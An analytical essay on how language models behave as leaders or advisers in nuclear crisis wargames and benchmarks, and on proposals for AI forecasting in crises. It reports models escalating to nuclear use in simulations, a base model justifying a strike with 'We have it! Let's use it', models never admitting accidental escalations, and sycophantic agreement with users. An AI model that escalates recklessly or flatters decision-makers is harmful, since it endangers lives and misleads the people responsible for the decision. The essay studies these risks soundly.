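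The researchers gave each action an escalation score, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 28 for conventional violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, but GPT-3.5 took so many actions that it launched about one per run. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps.

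The most alarming results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, and the stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't normally sell such models, though Rivera and colleagues point out that users can remove safety training fairly easily.

These models are now several generations old, and no people played the game for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with national security experts, in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state what the team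 would do.

### Payne's tournament

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of newer models in a game about nuclear escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

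On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option also had a number that the models could not see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The table shows the share of the 14 times each model played a leader in which it reached each of the main nuclear levels.

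| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row includes accidents. Any action at a nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating up to three steps further than the player intended. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened this way, after it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been warned of an imminent enemy first strike.

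Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In the nine games without one, it reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every time it faced another model. In the twelve games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it always reached that level and won six of its eight contests. In one scenario, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and used a nuclear weapon. In the open-ended games alone, it would have seemed restrained, perhaps too restrained.

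But the deadline games also had more frightening stories. The players read in one that hesitation meant annihilation, and in another that all options must be considered when a regime faces destruction. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Strategic threats gained much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models saw the outcome of every turn, so they could have learned that escalation gained territory. A player could win with a full nuclear attack if the opponent did not launch one on the same turn. Human players might well have used nuclear weapons under these rules too, but none took part in the tournament.

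Across roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that gave something up. The mildest option chosen was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Several scenarios described backing down as ruinous, which helps explain this result. Even so, a model that never chooses a concession may also leave concessions out when it advises on options, although Payne did not test this.

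The models also handled accidents badly. Only the side that had an accident knew it was unintended. That side was prompted to consider explaining, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, and opponents treated the accidents as aggression. In a real crisis, advice that mistook a malfunction for aggression could lead to war.

The models' forecasts are closer to an adviser's work than their actions are. Depending on the model, 51 to 66 per cent of forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move. That margin is loose at the lower end of the scale, where limited border probing is valued at 50 and all-out conventional war at 100. On the last turn of one deadline game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. The models were also predicting other language models, so even good forecasts would be weak evidence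 that they could predict a foreign leader.

### What the "95 per cent" counts

Reports of the tournament disagree about what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling and threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one tactical weapon went off in 20 of the 21 games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies the figure first to launched strikes and then to signalling.

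The confusion begins in the paper, which uses the 95 per cent figure for two different results. Both sides signalled a willingness to use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the "tactical use" level in 20 of the 21. Both can be true. The exception to the second is presumably the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) says that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, but the original paper reports that this happened in all 21.

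A game can reach the "tactical use" level without a weapon going off, because the level covers every option from 450 upwards, including a threat against cities at 850 and a final warning at 950. The paper mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and no one used a weapon later, nuclear weapons would have been used in 17 games, or 81 per cent. Accidents may also have pushed some players over the threshold.

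Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical use in about 75 per cent of games. That figure may come from the share of players who reached the tactical level, 32 out of 42. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls nuclear use "near-universal". That seems fair as a rough description, but the 95 per cent figure counts games in which at least one side reached a level on a scale, and doesn't measure how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike when someone asks for advice.

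### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to measuring that chance. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI put a standard set of questions to eight models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. Another 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The scenarios leave the countries unnamed so that the researchers could insert different real states into the same situation, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

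In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

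GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers here. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. An average game in the tournament involved about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the tournament's rules, stories and deadlines, and from opponents who were escalating too.

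The recommendations also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser might take that into account. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

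Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers compared otherwise identical prompts with and without a statement that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The statement raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. When the statement mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

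Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. The benchmark's prompts are all in English.

The models' results on escalation did not carry over to the other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models, which a test of crisis decisions alone would not have shown.

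### Why a moderate average is not enough

The models often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a prompt with its options in a new random order. Answers were the same across all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts.

| Model | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
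| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this disagreement is mild, as when a model recommends threatening conventional force in four runs and using it in the fifth. On 53 per cent of prompts, all five answers were of the same type (non-escalatory, conventional or nuclear). But on 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

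An average can hide how consistently a model answers. Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of their answers to 100 scenarios. Model A always does so in the same 20 scenarios and never in the rest. Reviewers could read those 20, decide whether they agreed, and know roughly what to expect in a similar crisis. Model B has a one-in-five chance of recommending a threat in every scenario. Testing would reveal that rate, but it could not show in advance which answer a president who asked once would get.

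DeepSeek is more like model B, because 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Much of its apparent aggression therefore came from answering the same prompts inconsistently.

If five officers separately ask model B the same question, the chance that at least one receives a nuclear recommendation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An officer who already wanted a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show superiors only that answer. Staff could reduce both problems by running each question many times and reporting all the results. The leader would then know that the answers varied, but still not which was right.

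Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency alone does not make a model's advice safe. Bad advice is easier to find in testing when a model repeats it every time, but only if the reviewers recognise it as bad.

Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results show that the models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than the people they would advise. Five experienced planners might well disagree on more than half of these scenarios, and one planner might answer differently a month later.

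### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that earlier experimenters made little attempt to control their models, and that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small, openly available model, and tried to reduce escalation with two methods that need no technical training.

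One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. At temperature *T*, each possible next piece has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its probability at temperature 1. If three pieces have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1, these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely piece.

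The other remedy was to add at most about 50 words to the instructions. One version summarised research on escalation. Another required the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions. A third required it to write down de-escalation strategies. The researchers ran each variant ten times.

| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
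|---|---:|---:|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The best prompt and the lowest temperature each cut violent escalation by more than 80 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country per run to none. The original average amounts to only about six nuclear actions across eight countries and ten runs, so chance may explain part of the drop. The countries still escalated over the two weeks, but their average escalation score on the last day was about 6.5 instead of 11.1.

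These improvements are large for so little effort, and they suggest that a high escalation rate is not a fixed property of language models. But a low escalation score does not mean that a model gives good advice. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that recommended doing nothing every day would therefore score better than all of their treatments.

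The researchers regard Mistral-7B as a hard test because it has had little safety training. But its score without the remedies was 6.37, lower than the scores of GPT-4 (9.78) and GPT-3.5 (20.87) in the original neutral scenario. If the scores are comparable, Mistral-7B was already fairly restrained, and the remedies may work less well on a model that escalates readily.

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give its most probable answer, whether that answer is cautious or aggressive. A lower temperature would probably have raised the 43 per cent agreement in the benchmark, where every model ran at temperature 1, but it would not stop answers from changing with the wording of the prompt. Elbaum and Panter note that in an earlier study, seven models differed widely in how much they escalated even at temperature 0.

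If 50 words can lower a model's share of nuclear answers, other words can presumably raise it. The benchmark's added sentences did so for three of the eight models, and a frightened officer might easily type something similar. A command could help prevent this by requiring everyone to use the same approved instructions, but whoever wrote them would then influence every recommendation, much as the planner who sets target values influences the best assignment of missiles.

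### What carries over to real advice

Rivera's and Payne's models played leaders whose actions took effect without anyone's approval. When a model only advises, people can reject its recommendations. Rivera and colleagues considered advice safer for this reason, but warned that officials might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. None of these experiments tested whether officials would do so by showing them a model's advice and recording their decisions.

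Payne's models were also playing characters. The prompts describe one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so some of the erratic play may have come from following the prompt. The benchmark is closer to real advice because its models made recommendations for a state, but each model had to choose from a fixed list of answers and could not request more information.

Choosing from a list is closer to ranking options than to writing them. Jensen and colleagues tested part of this difference by adding "None of the above" to some prompts. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all four subjects, they mostly combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 alternatives had a nuclear element. This is mildly reassuring about what models write when they have more freedom, but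 the sample is small. A multiple-choice test also cannot detect whether a model drafting the options would omit a good one.

The experiments also tested only one part of staff work, judging whether to escalate. They are evidence against relying on a model for that judgement, but not against using one to retrieve information, such as finding the parts of a war plan that depend on a damaged base.

Every model in these studies is older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models might be more consistent or more cautious, but these results can't show whether they are. A command considering a language model would have to test the exact version it planned to use, running each scenario many times and varying the wording. The command could learn a good deal about the model's consistency this way, but not whether its advice was good.

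## Proposals for generative AI as a crisis adviser

Some analysts want generative AI to advise leaders in nuclear crises, though none of them would let it make the decision. Nobody has shown that its advice is good, but leaders have to guess how an adversary will react with or without AI, and nobody has shown that human advisers guess well either.

### Forecasting how an adversary will react

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon use AI, including large language models, to estimate how an adversary would respond to American moves. The software would combine profiles of individual Chinese leaders, a model of how they make decisions, their assumed objectives, the forces on each side, and how much each side believes it has at stake.

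Peters imagines a war in which the United States is considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. The model might then produce this forecast:

| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---:|
| Large-scale conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| A nuclear strike that destroys the American base on Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

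Peters's figures illustrate what an output could look like and don't come from a model. The two nuclear responses add up to 12 per cent. A planner who had expected a conventional response would want to know that, particularly because China bases nuclear-armed submarines on Hainan and might see the strike as an attack on its deterrent.

Peters also describes a war in which China uses a nuclear weapon first. The President orders a nuclear strike in response but wants to avoid further escalation. The commander has the model compare several strike options and estimate which is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Peters insists that people must choose the course of action and the targets, and that the model's answer should be only one input to their decision. The proposed line would still forbid this use, because comparing the expected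 effects of options helps develop them.

He concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Few people would reject that conditional claim, but someone would have to find out whether AI does predict better.

### Checking a 2 per cent forecast

Suppose the model gives a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii, and a sceptic thinks the true figure is 10 per cent. The sceptic's figure makes the expected number of deaths from that response five times as high. Only a series of similar crises could settle the argument. If the sceptic is right, the chance that *n* independent crises all pass without such a strike is 0.9ⁿ. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis when it gives the observed result, or a more extreme one, a chance below 5 per cent:

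0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

It would therefore take 29 comparable crises without a strike to rule out the sceptic's 10 per cent. Even if the model's 2 per cent is exactly right, the chance of 29 crises in a row without a strike is only 0.98²⁹, or about 56 per cent. If China struck Hawaii exactly once, researchers would need 46 crises in all to rule out 10 per cent.

The United States has never bombed a naval base in a nuclear-armed state, so there is no close precedent for an American attack on Hainan. Ukraine has struck Russian naval bases, and India struck Pakistani air bases in 2025, without a nuclear response. The forecast would depend on how similar someone judged these cases to be.

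A forecast can also prevent its own test, if planners abandon the Hainan strike because of it.

Comparing strike options requires even more data. Researchers would need more than 1,100 uses of each option to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 2 per cent and a 4 per cent risk at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Peters could answer that a commander needs only the right ranking, and a model that doubled every risk would still rank the options correctly. But the ranking could be wrong if the errors differed between options, for example because the model overlooked the submarines at one base.

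A more practical test is to pool many questions. If a model gives a 2 per cent chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, such as coups, border clashes and missile tests, about 20 should happen. If 100 happen, the model is badly overconfident. Engineers could run this test on world politics in general, and conventional crises would provide some outcomes like those in the first two rows of Peters's table. A good score would be evidence of forecasting skill, but weaker evidence that the model can predict whether a leader will use nuclear weapons, because the pool would contain no case in which a leader did.

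### Human forecasts have the same problem

John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, and nobody can say whether he was right. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, the researcher Leo Keay writes that nuclear theory has relied for decades on a few historical crises, theoretical models and limited wargames.

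Forbidding a model's forecast only because it can't be checked would also rule out forecasts from every human adviser, and a president can't choose a response without some expectation of what it will lead to. A model has an advantage over human advisers because analysts can run the same question a thousand times, change one assumption, and see how much the forecast changes.

But relying on one model can also lead advisers to make the same mistakes. A diplomat, a general and an intelligence analyst have learned about China in different ways, so their mistakes will often differ. If all three consult the same model before they meet the President, its mistakes can reach the President through each of them. Peters's single input would then become several, and the President might take their agreement for confirmation. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that AI could become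 "an input, or even the input" in decisions on nuclear use.

They also worry that people will mistake a model's text for the product of careful reasoning. People could easily make this mistake with a figure of 2 per cent, because it looks more precise than a remark that something is unlikely. Peters's model would be less misleading if it showed the range of figures that different assumptions produce. For instance, if it gave a nuclear risk of between 1 and 25 per cent, depending on how China sees the submarines, planners would know that they need to investigate China's view.

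### Seeing the crisis from the other side

Holmes and Wheeler, two international relations scholars, argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand the other side's motives and find restrained options. They want AI to complement human judgement, partly because it can't experience the fear and trust that influence the people involved. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their paper, which uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

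In 1962 Kennedy rejected air strikes on Cuba in favour of a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that he offered to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had told Kennedy that Khrushchev needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. A generative model might make the same suggestion to a leader without such an adviser, but it would have to rely on what people had written about Khrushchev, whom Thompson knew personally.

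A suggestion like Thompson's is useful even without a reliable probability. Advisers can discuss whether it fits what they know, and diplomats can make the other side an offer and see the response. The proposed line would still rule out such a suggestion from an AI system, because the system would be helping to write an option.

A small wargame provides some evidence that models can widen the range of options. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis that George Mason University held in December 2023. A team of people played senior American officials, and GPT-4, without special training for the task, played the same officials separately. University staff played China against each.

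GPT-4 was more defensive and put more weight on high-level diplomacy to reduce tension. It also recommended measures the human team never considered, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications campaign. The human players said afterwards they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an AI assistant or a staff member had raised them.

Despite GPT-4's restraint, China attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in the game against it. China backed down in the game against the human team, which had threatened force and sent escorts through a Chinese blockade. Jaffer and Jones think that GPT-4's caution may have encouraged the attack. This was only one game, with Americans playing China and some contact between the teams, so it doesn't prove that restraint fails, but it is a reason not to assume that a de-escalating adviser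 is a good one.

GPT-4 also ignored some direct questions and stuck to its early priorities while the human team moved on to strategic concerns. Newer models may not have these faults. The finding about missed options will probably hold for longer, because it depends mainly on how many options a busy group can think of in a crisis.

### An algorithm that argues against an attack

In the War on the Rocks article *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposed an algorithm for use when warning systems report an attack. It would look for evidence that the alarm was false and present the case for restraint to frightened officials. He modeled this role on Stanislav Petrov and Leonard Perroots, who both responded with restraint to alarming signs in 1983. He wanted the algorithm to consider more than technical data and suggested training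 it on past false alarms.

Training an algorithm only on past false alarms would fail. The record contains no nuclear missile attack, so an algorithm that classified everything as a false alarm would get every recorded case right. To learn to tell false alarms from attacks, it would need simulated attacks, and its developers would have to guess what a real one looks like.

There is also a problem when the algorithm finds nothing wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds an innocent explanation for 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly finds one for 5 per cent of real attacks. In the earlier example of missile warning, a single alert had about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the algorithm finds an innocent explanation, that chance falls to about 0.05 per cent. If it finds none, the chance rises to about 9 per cent:

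odds of attack ≈ (99 / 10,000) × (0.95 / 0.10) ≈ 0.094

A failed search for an innocent explanation is therefore evidence of an attack, and officials might give it too much weight. Sankaran aimed partly to reassure leaders that the action they were approving was justified. RSIS (2025), an international affairs school in Singapore, published a warning that a person who must launch a weapon would feel less pressure if AI had supported the decision, which would probably make a launch more likely. This psychological effect is plausible but has not been measured. The 5 per cent figure in the example also cannot be measured without real attacks.

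The idea works better if the algorithm suggests questions instead of estimating a probability. During the false alarm of November 1979, it could have suggested that someone check for a training tape and ask the radar sites what they saw. In 1995, it could have suggested looking for a launch notice from Norway. Officers could check each suggestion within minutes, and a bad one would waste a little of their time. This use of a generative model meets the standard that justifies AI in missile detection, because people can check the results, but the proposed line between sensing and generative decision support would exclude it.

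### Synthetic foresight

Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, makes the most developed argument against using generative AI as a crisis adviser. He calls its simulations of an adversary's intentions, possible routes to escalation, and imagined futures "synthetic foresight". Planners traditionally separate forecasting, which estimates how likely something is, from foresight, which explores what could happen so that they are less surprised. Johnson thinks generative AI blurs the two, because it can attach a percentage to an imagined scenario and make it look like a prediction.

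His first concern is that unlikely escalation will come to seem normal. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements, planners may start to treat that response as standard and build it into doctrine. Several simulations support part of this concern, since language models escalated readily in them, though GPT-4 was fairly restrained in the George Mason game. The effect on planners is conjecture, but plausible. In 1,000 runs of Peters's Hainan example, China would strike Hawaii about 20 times. Those runs would be the most memorable, and an officer could spend a whole briefing on them.

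Johnson also expects models to misread an adversary's intent and present the mistake with false certainty. After American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran attacked a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, and analysts recognised this as restraint. He suggests that a generative system might have interpreted the attack only as aggression. This claim is hypothetical, but researchers could test it by giving current models the facts available that day. The models might well identify the restraint.

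There is better evidence that people misinterpret what machines do. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) cites an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg on accidents that killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon was responsible than when only a human operator was. American leaders could make the same mistake by assuming that an adversary's action was deliberate when it resulted from bad advice from the adversary's own AI.

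Johnson's third concern is a feedback loop in which scenarios generated on each side change how both sides behave. In his fictional example, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert level. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, and China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire processes the mobilisation as confirmation of its forecast and raises its estimate to 95 per cent.

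The story and a second one about India and Pakistan are both fiction. Johnson wrote them with help from language models, including ChatGPT, partly to see how such models describe a crisis. The stories show how a feedback loop could work, but not how likely it is. States have misread each other's precautions without AI, and the Soviet RYAN programme could provoke some of the warning signs it was meant to detect.

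The story contains a specific error that engineers could look for. Raising its estimate from 82 to 95 per cent implies that Starfire treated the mobilisation as about four times as likely if China was planning to attack as if it was not. But China was reacting to the American alert, and might have mobilised in either case. If it was equally likely to mobilise in both, the estimate should have stayed at 82 per cent. A model should account for what its own side has just done, and testers could check this by changing only that fact.

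### Distrust, deference and agreement

People may distrust an AI crisis adviser instead of obeying it. In a Taiwan wargame hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh asked experts on technology and the region to discuss an imagined Chinese blockade. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. Johnson writes that leaders in the wargame delayed their decisions to examine the AI system's reasoning, but the original account is more modest.

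The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, so it became one more source they had to assess before trusting it. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions, but nobody measured a delay, and no actual leader took part.

The extra questions are a good sign if there is time for them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the aim as matching people's trust in a technology to its real performance. Test results can help people do this for a missile detector, but nobody knows how well a model forecasts nuclear crises, so leaders can't tell whether they trust it too much or too little.

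Chivvis and Kavanagh also found reasons to expect people to defer to AI. One participant compared having AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst might not want to contradict a system that colleagues regard as all-knowing, and the group could settle on the system's view. The agency that owned the system would gain influence too. Chivvis and Kavanagh think this would probably be the Pentagon, because it has the money, and its assistant might recommend different actions from one the State Department built.

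Whether AI widens or narrows the options may depend on when people see its suggestions. Chivvis and Kavanagh hope that it could counteract anchoring, the tendency to fixate on the first option presented. But a fast model could easily supply that first option. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on early ideas, and that many of the most dangerous proposals of the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days and were dropped after further discussion. As a simple precaution, advisers could list their own options before anyone sees the model's.

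Another risk is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that support their views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the tendency in five AI assistants, which often abandoned a correct answer when a user merely questioned it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model too flattering.

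These findings come from ordinary conversations, not military use, but they weaken the reassuring argument in AI Frontiers that political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow AI advice that contradicts their own judgement. That may be true, but a sycophantic model would seldom contradict them. A president who already favoured striking Hainan could ask whether China was really likely to use nuclear weapons, receive a comforting answer, and feel that an independent adviser had agreed.

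Human advisers also flatter leaders, and Soviet officers in London sent Moscow alarming reports that they did not believe. But sycophancy in a model is fairly easy to measure. Testers can ask it the Hainan question as an officer who favours the strike, as one who opposes it, and in neutral words. They don't need to know the true risk, because any consistent difference between the answers shows how much the user's view influences the model.

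### Peacetime planning and an incoming attack

Keay wants to use language models to explore how wars might escalate, not to predict what will happen. He gives a model documents on doctrine, past crises and wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the model hundreds of times. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030. In the simulations, a side tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a regional conventional war, rather than when its state is close to collapse. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and few runs end in a decisive victory.

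RUSI's article reports that tabletop exercises with people led to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most likely. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the model had already received lessons from wargames and may have repeated them. Planners can still treat the result as a hypothesis and test it before anyone's life depends on it. They can look for evidence against it in Chinese doctrine, change the documents, or ask a different group of experts to play the same war.

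A president would have only a few minutes to respond to a missile attack, which is too little time to ask the questions that the Carnegie experts asked or to compare several runs of a model with different assumptions. The benefit would also be smaller, because staff have already prepared options. Leaders would be least able to judge a new forecast of the adversary's reaction at that point, and they might also be most willing to accept it.

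The case for restriction is therefore much stronger during an attack than in peacetime. When missiles may be in flight, it makes sense to ban AI-generated forecasts, rankings and recommendations, except for suggested checks that officers can complete quickly. In peacetime, a complete ban would deprive planners of a useful way to find gaps in their thinking, and the argument that nobody can verify AI forecasts applies equally to the human theories planners would use instead.

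Peacetime use still carries risks. Johnson's concern that unlikely escalation could come to seem normal applies mainly then, when planners spend months writing doctrine and preparing options. Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule would help planners trace generated scenarios. Planners could also require independent support for a model's assumptions before including them in a plan.

A crisis that lasts for days falls between the two. Leaders would have time to consider a suggestion like Thompson's and to consult people who know the adversary, but they could not check whether the chance of a nuclear reply was 2 per cent or 10. A reasonable rule would let a model suggest options and objections after the advisers had written their own, but would keep its estimates of the chance of nuclear use out of the President's briefing.

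## AI in conventional operations that feeds nuclear decisions

A rule that keeps an AI model's estimates out of the President's briefing works only if someone knows which estimates came from a model. Officials can decide what software to install in a nuclear command post, but they have much less control over the intelligence reports and conventional war plans that arrive from outside. American staff now use generative tools for both.

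### Shanahan's argument

John Shanahan ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, and later headed the Pentagon's AI centre. His concern about false confidence extends well beyond nuclear systems. He warns that errors could spread from one AI system to the next, and that leaders may not know when AI in a sensor network or a conventional planning tool has shaped what they are told. He expects AI agents, which act on their own across several systems, to make these problems harder to control.

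Small error rates add up when a report passes through a chain of systems. If five systems each handle the report correctly 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it arrives intact with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Testers who examined each system separately would miss this. Shanahan doubts that any simulation could capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and many more non-nuclear networks feed into them. An adversary could also attack the weakest system in the chain, for instance with a forged video of a general.

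Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule for assessments supporting nuclear options is sensible, but it has a gap when planners reuse text written for other purposes. An analyst writing about troop movements doesn't know that a nuclear planner will later borrow a paragraph, and the planner may then have no way to find out how the analyst wrote it. Closing this gap would require recording the use of AI when the text is first written.

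### Uses well before a launch decision

CSIS's *Left of Launch* (the "left" is the earlier part of a timeline) groups the likely uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise into four areas:

- security and defence;
- intelligence and warning;
- modelling, simulation, optimisation and data analysis;
- logistics and maintenance.

In one example, a vision model detects that an adversary's mobile missile launchers are moving, and software decides where satellites should look next. A person still makes any decision about nuclear use, but what that person knows depends on where the satellites looked. If no satellite photographed a launcher, the report contains no error that would alert a reviewer to the omission. CSIS expects that excluding AI from some of this work will not be reasonable or feasible, and recommends managing the risk instead.

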